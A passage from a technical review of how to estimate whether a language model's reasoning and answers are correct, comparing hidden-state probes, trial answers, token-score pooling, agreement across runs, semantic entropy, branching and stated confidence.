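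Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that the signal varies even within one task. Using 12 models and four sets of factual questions, they blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called an answer question-anchored if this reversed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Sorting answers this way guarantees some difference between the groups, so their second test is more informative. When they removed the question and ran only the answer through the model, the probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

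Question-anchored answers were more often right and concerned better-known subjects, so on obscure subjects a probe may mostly detect whether an answer looks true. That would be little help with the Alder Bridge, where 1889 looks as plausible as 1894. Luo and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each group and weighted the two by which group the answer seemed to belong to. On TriviaQA, this raised AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.776 to 0.812. Adjusting the attention between answer and question raised it to 0.831.

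### Finding the informative token

Many researchers still probe the last token of a statement, such as the full stop in "Boston is in the US." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this assumes the model carries all the relevant information forward to the end. They prefer to probe where the statement becomes true or false. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value yet, but conventional probes confidently classified even words like "the" and "city" as true or false.

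sAwMIL learns which tokens are informative. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items. Here the bag is a statement and the items are its tokens' hidden states. To build a probe for true statements, it first trains a classifier on the assumption that at least one token in every true statement carries the signal and no token in any other statement does. This classifier then scores the tokens of the true statements. Tokens that score above a chosen cut-off become positive examples if they lie in the part that settles the truth of the statement ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"). All other tokens become negative examples, and a second classifier learns from these labels.

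Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for false statements and for a third class, "neither", and combine the three scores into probabilities. Their "neither" examples are statements about invented places, medicines and words. The third class suits the Alder Bridge example because a model that has learned nothing about the bridge has no basis for calling the date 1889 true or false.

They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Conventional probes did much worse when scoring every token of a statement, while sAwMIL's performance held steady and transferred better to new topics. However, a conventional probe with the same three classes did about as well as sAwMIL at the last token on the topic it was trained on. The last token of a short statement is evidently a reasonable place to probe, and Orgad and colleagues' results are better evidence against relying on it in longer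 answers. sAwMIL also had an advantage because the researchers marked in advance where each short statement became true or false. In a trace of several thousand tokens, someone would first have to find those places.

### Probing intermediate answers

Long traces often contain several candidate answers, which are natural places to probe. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided traces into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk, if there was one, and compared it with the correct answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

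The probe's input is e, the last-layer hidden state at the final token of the chunk. Its output is the estimated probability that the chunk's answer is right:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights W and b. Most intermediate answers were right, so the training loss gave right answers less weight to balance the two classes. Many of the best probes turned out not to need the middle layer, which means that a linear classifier was enough.

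They tested six reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, although that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and was mostly below 0.1. The next table shows how well probes for one 8-billion-parameter model transferred, with ECE in brackets.

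| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Ranking transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. Probes trained on other datasets were poorly calibrated on AIME, which is much harder, with an ECE of 0.25 or more, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME itself. Part of the reason may be that only 35 per cent of this model's intermediate answers were right on AIME, against 71 per cent on GSM8K and 77 per cent on MATH. A probe trained where most answers are right will tend to overestimate how likely answers are to be right on datasets where fewer are.

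Zhang and colleagues also probed the ends of earlier paragraphs to see whether they could predict if the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, accuracy was 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 per cent halfway and 79 per cent at its peak near the end. Even the peak was only slightly better than always predicting "right", which would be correct about 77 per cent of the time. But AUROC, which can't be raised by that strategy, also rose towards the answer.

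The probe can also decide when to stop. It scores each intermediate answer in turn, and the system accepts the first one that scores above a threshold. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a threshold of 0.9 matched the full traces' accuracy of 88.6 per cent with 19 per cent fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24 per cent fewer tokens and gave 88.2 per cent, a difference of about two problems. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with about 82.5 per cent for stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers with a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore does more than shorten traces that often run too long.

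### Forcing a trial answer

When a trace hasn't yet stated an answer, a monitor can force one. It copies the text so far, adds a phrase to prompt an answer, and records what the model writes. It then discards the copy, and the original trace continues.

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, describe several ways to use these trial answers. DEER asks for one at words such as "wait", and computes a confidence from the highest probability at each of the answer's l tokens:

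C = (max p₁ × max p₂ × … × max pₗ)^(1/l).

If C exceeds a threshold, the model stops reasoning. Taking the l-th root corrects for the answer's length, but it can also overstate the model's confidence. Suppose a model writes years as two tokens, "18" and "89". All four candidate years for the Alder Bridge begin with "18", so the two probabilities might be 1 and 0.40. C is √0.40, or about 0.63, although the model assigns the year a probability of only 0.40.

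Dynasor prompts the model for trial answers at regular intervals and stops once several in a row agree, without using probability. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of stopping rule in *CALM*, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When consecutive trial answers first agreed, 46.0 per cent were right, compared with 56.4 per cent of the model's answers when it continued to the end.

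They then compared several methods on five benchmarks, with these averages for the same model:

| Method | When it stops the reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Never | 64.6% | – |
| Answer Convergence | Trial answers at consecutive reasoning steps agree | 36.1% | 83% |
| Dynasor | Trial answers at fixed intervals agree | 57.4% | 33% |
| DEER | Trial answer's confidence passes a threshold | 64.5% | 19% |
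| CALM (soft version) | Never, but it suppresses "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after agreement | 66.5% | 21% |

DEER's accuracy is higher partly because it stops later, so the table doesn't compare the signals at equal reasoning length. But agreement between neighbouring trial answers is bound to be weak evidence, because the two answers depend on almost the same text. If that text contains a wrong guess, both will probably repeat it.

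Forcing an answer may also make the model look more committed than it was. Dynasor's prompt includes the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and the most natural continuation is a confident answer. In the bridge trace, a prompt like this could make the model give a year before it had mentioned one, and the probability of that year would be conditional on the false announcement. A high C shows what the model would answer if forced, which may differ from what it would conclude if left alone.

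Discarding the copy keeps the trial answer from affecting the rest of the trace. Trial answers left in the context could well discourage revision, since Gemma changed its answer less often in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when it could see its first one. Liu and colleagues discarded every trial answer, so we can't tell from their experiments whether this happens. A direct test would run the same traces with trial answers kept and discarded, and count how often the final answers differed.

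Early stopping commits the model more obviously, because it makes a provisional answer final. The ten-point gap on OlympiadBench measures how much performance the model loses by stopping too soon, whether it would have corrected a mistake or needed more steps to finish.

The same signals are much less useful before the model starts reasoning. Tan and colleagues used them to decide whether a model needed to reason about a problem. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.0 per cent of MATH-500 problems with reasoning and 78.0 per cent without. With either DEER or a probe, the model skipped reasoning on only 8 per cent of problems and saved about 4 or 5 per cent of the tokens. When the decision was based on the model's stated confidence, the model skipped reasoning on 77 per cent of problems, and accuracy fell to 82.6 per cent.

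### Monitors that score every token

A monitor that runs during generation often can't identify which tokens will turn out to matter. It can score every token, but then it needs a pooling rule to combine the scores. The choice of rule can reverse which of two traces is rated more likely to contain a false claim. Suppose a probe scores each token in two invented 400-token traces by the estimated chance that it belongs to a false claim. Trace C contains a false date whose three tokens score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Trace D is entirely correct, but one token in a heading scores 0.85. All other tokens in both traces score 0.05.

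| Pooling rule | Trace C (false date) | Trace D (all correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Maximum of all tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Maximum within the date | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The mean almost hides the effect of the false date, and the maximum ranks the correct trace as more suspicious. Averaging over neighbouring tokens removes the stray peak. Taking the maximum within the date works best but requires knowing where the date is.

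Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a monitor for names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude used web search to label each detail in thousands of long answers as supported or not. A wrong detail often has only one wrong token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The team therefore scored each detail by its highest-scoring token and gradually shifted the training towards that maximum. This trains the monitor to give at least one token in a false detail a high score and every token in a true detail a low score.

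On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected errors in individual details with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for both entropy and semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model raised this to 0.90. The labels were imperfect, since in a test with planted errors the labelling procedure caught 81 per cent of them but also flagged 16 per cent of the correct details. This method can also miss errors in which every detail is real but the relation between them is false, such as a claim that a real academy elected a real scientist when it never did.

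Obeso and colleagues also applied the probe to mathematics, which has no such details to mark, by taking its maximum score over the whole solution. The linear probe beat semantic entropy for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.86 against 0.79), but the two were about equal for the 8-billion-parameter model (0.845 and 0.852). The maximum also tends to rise with length. If each harmless token independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for 100 tokens and 99 per cent for 5,000. Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so a maximum could detect some of them through length alone.

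For the same reason, it is risky to stop a model at the first suspicious token. In another experiment, the system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token crossed the threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced similar choices with monitors that Google DeepMind has since deployed. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the user's input, so the results are relevant to pooling across tokens but not to judging whether an answer is correct. Averaging dilutes the signal when only a small part of a long prompt is harmful. Weighted averages, in which the probe learns which tokens to emphasise, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead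 took the maximum across tokens for each of several learned scores, or the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

Other comparisons seem to favour a single position. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 for a compliance probe at the last token, 0.885 with the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 with the mean. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), switching from the last token to the maximum lowered performance on truthfulness by up to 0.10. But that probe was trained only on last tokens, and the paper notes that one trained on every token might do better. Training only on last tokens may also explain why conventional probes did so badly when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied them to whole statements. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling on the grounds that each hidden state compresses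 the text before it, so combining many can recover information that no single one keeps.

### Correctness, difficulty and the model's own choice

A probe can achieve a high AUROC without detecting anything about the reasoning. Suppose a model gets one problem right in 90 per cent of its attempts and another right in 10 per cent, and a probe scores every attempt by its problem's success rate. The probe can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. But if researchers pool equal numbers of attempts at both problems and draw one right and one wrong attempt at random, the right one will come from the easier problem and the wrong one from the harder problem 81 per cent of the time. Another 18 per cent of pairs will come from the same problem and count as ties, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

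*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a probe that predicted success well across different problems but no better than chance among attempts at the same problem. Across 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, scoring each one by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using any of the solution's text. Bulut also trained a probe, following a published design, on the hidden states of the first four tokens of each trace. Its AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled and 0.496 when it ranked attempts at the same problem. The same-problem result remained indistinguishable from chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens. A later version trained specifically to compare attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556.

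Hidden states contain information about a problem's difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) decoded difficulty at every layer before the model had written anything, though surface features of the problem's text explained about half of the probe's output. Simple baselines can also beat probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a rule based on length in all 20 runs of one evaluation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with ten visible features of written conclusions, such as length and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818, mainly because the models' wrong answers were often unfinished fragments.

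Bulut's result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues. They probed tokens where the model had just given an answer, and their traces often contained both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Bulut predicts that their scores would shrink substantially if answers were compared only with others for the same problem. That seems likely, since their AUROCs pool intermediate answers from many problems, but the size of the drop is untested.

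For short answers, Orgad and colleagues have already run a similar test. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy rose on all three data sets, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. Some of the large gains came on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Question difficulty can't explain the gains, because the probe was choosing among answers to the same question. On the questions the model usually got wrong, the probe also can't have been detecting only which answer the model favoured, because that answer was wrong.

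In longer answers, a probe may detect how close the model is to reaching a conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question. The paper then compared 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78 per cent of the pairs, and in those pairs the probe ranked the right answer higher 76 per cent of the time. In the other pairs, it ranked the right answer higher 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

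Intermediate answers could have the same problem if wrong ones tend to come early in a trace and right ones late. A fair test would compare right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question at similar points in the trace, and it would include traces where the model keeps a wrong answer to the end.

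## Comparing separate runs instead of reading one

Token scores, trial answers and probes all depend on a single trace, so an early guess such as 1889 can affect all of them. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure uncertainty across traces, by asking the model the same question in several separate runs and counting how often the answers agree. The model may be more likely to repeat a guess it made earlier in the same run, but that guess can't influence the other runs.

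### Agreement and semantic entropy

Four of the ten invented runs on the bridge question gave the most common answer, 1889, so agreement, which many papers call self-consistency, was 0.4. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the model's true rate of answering 1889 is 0.4, the share in ten runs has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 0.15. With two runs, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1.

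Agreement ignores how the other answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, takes them into account and also deals with differences in wording. Suppose the ten answers come in eight wordings:

| Year | Wordings, with number of runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | "1889" (2), "In 1889" (1), "It opened in 1889" (1) | 0.4 |
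| 1894 | "1894" (2), "It opened in 1894" (1) | 0.3 |
| 1891 | "1891" (1), "In 1891" (1) | 0.2 |
| 1887 | "1887" (1) | 0.1 |

Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.92 bits. To remove the uncertainty that comes from wording, a second language model checks whether the two answers in each pair entail each other, given the question, and groups those that do. The entropy over the four resulting groups is 1.85 bits.

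The original method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added the version used here, which only counts the runs in each group and so doesn't need token probabilities. It performed about as well as the original.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tests semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of models and data sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). This is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, but it doesn't test the method on long traces, because the models answered in one sentence without reasoning first. Grouping can also make a model look uncertain about an answer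 it had right, as when the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups.

### Averaging over runs doesn't measure disagreement

Sampling several runs only helps if the score compares them. Suppose each of the ten bridge runs ends with a probability of 0.97 for its own year and 0.01 for each of the other three. The average probability of the chosen answer is 0.97, even though the runs give different years. To detect this disagreement from token probabilities, one has to average the probability of the same year across all ten runs, including those that gave another answer. For 1889, the answer in four runs, that average is 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.39.

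Entropy splits into two parts in the same way:

H(answer | question) = average H(answer | question, trace) + I(answer; trace | question).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty left at the end of a typical trace. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which trace the model wrote. In the bridge example, the total is 1.86 bits, with 0.24 within runs and 1.62 between them. Averaging final-answer entropies over runs captures only the 0.24 bits within runs. This may be why sequence entropy, which averages the negative log probability of each run's own answer, ranked answers so badly on MathVista in Welch and colleagues' experiment, while agreement still worked well.

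### Agreement compared with signals from one run

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) compared agreement between runs with token-level uncertainty in a single run. They ran Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B 15 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The single-run score came from a classifier that used the mean and maximum of five token measures, such as entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens.

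With failures as the target, PR-AUC was about 0.42 for the single-run score and 0.78 for agreement. Combining the two raised PR-AUC over agreement alone by 0.026 for Gemma, 0.035 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.045 for the larger one, but all three confidence intervals included zero. Thoria and colleagues point out that all three differences were positive. This is weak evidence, because if combining the scores had no real effect, all three would still be positive by chance about one time in eight.

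The single-run score was more useful for deciding which questions needed the extra runs. For Gemma, skipping the 30 per cent of questions with the most confident single runs missed none of the 20 failures that the 15-run procedure produced. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same was true of the most confident 20 per cent. Skipping questions at random would match these results less than 1 per cent of the time. However, this method worked only when the researchers computed the score without the text after the final answer.

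The agreement measure used 15 times as much text, and averaging token scores is a fairly weak way to use a single trace. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) instead compared agreement with stated confidence, using three reasoning models and 17 tasks. With several runs, they averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the unweighted average of that number and agreement. The table gives AUROC.

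| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.754 | 0.803 |

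On GPQA, a single stated confidence ranked answers almost as well as agreement over eight runs. So a measurement from one trace can be nearly as good as agreement, even though it depends on everything the model has written. But with eight runs, agreement did better than stated confidence on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on the 60 AIME problems (0.900 against 0.817).

The combined score with two runs beat either signal with eight runs in all three subject areas, though not on GPQA alone. This suggests the two signals contain different information. Agreement doesn't use the reasoning, so it can't distinguish a careful check from a guess. Stated confidence can reflect a check, but it can also be based on a mistake that a fresh run would avoid.

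Podolak and Verma's results seem to conflict with this, since semantic entropy beat stated confidence throughout their experiment, but they sampled short answers without reasoning. In a test with equal token budgets, Del and colleagues found that agreement between runs was much less informative when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. A long trace may already consider and reject the alternatives that would otherwise show up as different answers across runs.

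### Branching from points inside a trace

Agreement between runs measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, so it can't show where in a trace the model settled on an answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) finds where this happens by starting new runs from successive points in the same trace.

First, the model writes one trace, always taking the most probable token. At each position, the researchers list the alternative tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. They put each alternative into the text in turn and sample 30 continuations from it. Then they count the final answers, weighting each alternative by its probability:

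oₜ(a) = Σ p(w | text before t) × (share of continuations after w that end in answer a),

where the sum runs over the alternatives w at position t. The result, oₜ, is the distribution of final answers that the model could still reach from that point.

In the bridge trace, suppose that 95 per cent of continuations end in 1889 once the model has written that year, and 2 per cent do if it has written any other year. Just before the first mention, the chance of ending in 1889 is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02, or about 0.39. One token later, if the model has written 1889, it is 0.95. Agreement between runs estimates this chance at the start of a trace, and just before the final answer the chance is the answer's token probability. Branching estimates it at the points in between, which shows where the rise happens.

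Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, remained the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", the first word of "Mia Sara", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara. The leading answer was Robin Tunney at the first token, with about 40 per cent confidence, and Mia Sara at the last, with about 100 per cent. Supporters of measuring at the first mention would predict this pattern.

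Other shifts happened where no candidate answer appeared. In a school mathematics problem, the likely answer changed depending on whether the model opened a bracket for a side remark. Bigelow and colleagues call positions like these forking tokens. They detected at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent of MMLU questions, 27 per cent of GSM8K problems and none of the coin-flip puzzles.

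Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, branched by sentence instead of by token, sampling 100 continuations at each sentence. They used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard mathematics problems. They also tried forcing an immediate answer at each sentence. Calculations changed the outcome most when the model had to answer immediately, but plans and changes of course had the largest effect when it could continue normally.

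A plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable, but a forced answer comes before the model has done that calculation. The forced answer can therefore look uncertain even after the model has chosen the approach that will determine its final answer.

Branching is expensive. The GPT-3.5 experiment used about a million tokens per trace, which cost about $2. Reasoning models produce much longer traces. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

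Some of the apparent movement is also noise. An answer share of 0.4 estimated from 30 continuations has a standard error of about 0.09. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. With 200 or more continuations per point, the curves became smooth except at a few forks. Pooling neighbouring points between forks located the forks as accurately with about a quarter of the budget. But pooling did not help near the largest forks, where a monitor most needs accurate measurements.

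A method that needs less compute branches only once. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) generates the first 2,048 tokens of a trace, finds the token the model was least confident in, and samples 32 continuations from that point. A majority vote over these continuations used 3 to 30 per cent fewer tokens than 32 full runs. Accuracy was usually similar, but for one model it fell from 66.9 to 62.1 per cent on GPQA.

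The experiment did not test votes from one branching point as a measure of uncertainty, and they are less suitable for that purpose. All 32 continuations share the text before the branch, so if that text contains a wrong assumption, they may agree because they all inherited it. Separate runs were meant to solve this problem.

### Errors that every run repeats

Separate runs have no text in common except the question, but they come from the same model, so they can all repeat a falsehood it learned in training. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and say that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

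Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

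They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two data sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

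The first row follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. When all the samples agree, it is close to zero, so these errors look at least as certain as any right answer. In the other rows, token probability also did badly, so going back to a single run doesn't automatically solve the problem. But probes still worked fairly well, which is a good reason to keep reading hidden states even when agreement is high.

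The definition depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely, so some of these errors might have varied between runs at a temperature of 1.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used a temperature of 1 and still found many confident errors. The study analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. The rank correlation between agreement among samples and a correct majority answer ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59 across settings.

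GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the worst case. On GPQA, it reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. On 28 per cent of the questions, agreement was at least 80 per cent and accuracy was at most 30 per cent. Shuffling the answer options showed that part of the agreement came from their position, so anyone using agreement on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between runs.

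These rates depend on the model and the task. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and got only about half of the GPQA questions right by majority vote. In Thoria and colleagues' experiment, the 15-run procedure failed on only 10 to 12 per cent of GPQA questions for the two models with reported counts. Step-by-step reasoning also seems to help. With it, 28 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent without it.

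### Checking with a different model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to bring in a second model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

(1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the second model's probe),

with λ chosen on held-out data. For probes trained and tested on the same data set, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. The idea rests on the observation that models tend to have different blind spots. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 per cent led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently.

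Other studies found much more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often share wrong answers, and that more accurate models do so more often.

The 87 per cent figure counts only models that were already wrong, which had few wrong options to choose from, while the 9.6 per cent figure includes all the questions that the larger Llama model got right. A second model can therefore catch many errors when it knows more than the first, but two models that agree on an answer may both be wrong.

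Shared mistakes are particularly damaging to a simple vote. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Some of the shortfall is probably due to weaker models' votes counting equally.

A probe can avoid that problem by giving more weight to the better model. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers with the 72-billion-parameter version, the best value of λ was 1, so the final score ignored the smaller model's hidden states. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a stronger model, which developers of the strongest models can't do. Weaker verifiers helped less. On the same answers, one 3-billion-parameter model raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, and another raised it to 0.845.

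## Whether a late reading measures correctness or commitment

Separate runs and second models require extra compute, so many systems still rely on a single confidence reading at the end of one run. The rival views differ on whether that reading reflects evidence for the answer or commitment to it. If it reflects evidence, reasoning should raise confidence more for right answers than for wrong ones. If it reflects commitment, confidence should rise for both, and it should predict whether the model will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

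Whether confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones seems to depend on the measure. In Welch and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the final answer rose by almost the same amount for both. In Finlay and colleagues' specially trained model, stated confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. Researchers have to give a model a chance to withdraw its answers to find out which ones it will keep.

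### Confidence and the decision to keep an answer

Kumaran did this in two stages. In the first, the model answers a question and then, in a separate call, states its confidence in that answer. The prompts in this stage don't mention the option of withdrawing the answer. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option. A neutral prompt without the warning gave much the same results.

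Four models answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B with thinking turned off. The questions came from multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten. The token-based measure was the probability of the chosen option, calibrated with a temperature fitted on separate questions. For each measure, Kumaran computed

decision–truth gap = AUROC(commit or abstain) − AUROC(right or wrong).

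A positive gap means that the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

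The last median leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it stated 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers.

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the confidence. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on half its answers and 60 per cent on the rest, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. If it commits to every answer at 90 per cent and abstains on the others, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because some of the 90 per cent answers are wrong and many of the 60 per cent answers are right, so the gap is 0.30.

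Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, by fitting a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and keeping the residual. A high residual means that the model stated more confidence than the line predicts from its token probability. For the ten-class scale, the residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and data set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. Removing stated confidence from token probability instead left a residual that predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

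Kumaran concludes that stated confidence isn't merely a noisy estimate of correctness, but includes a separate readiness to commit. The residuals don't fully establish this. If the model abstained whenever a noisy estimate was low, the noise would affect both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain. The noise would then predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. So "readiness to commit" may just be an error shared by the stated confidence and the decision. The difference hardly matters to a user, because either way part of the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

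The prompts may also have favoured a link between stated confidence and the decision. Both showed the model its "previous answer" and asked for a judgement on it, whereas the token probability was measured as the model chose that answer. A fairer comparison would include a token probability measured after the model had seen its answer, such as P(True).

That difference in timing also helps explain why token probability did better here. These models answered immediately, so the final answer was also the first one mentioned, as in Gabriel and Wang's experiment, and no reasoning in favor of one option came before it. Kumaran's result is therefore compatible with token probabilities performing poorly after long reasoning. It also gives some support to measuring before the model commits, although the early and late readings differed in kind as well as timing.

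### Models that reason first

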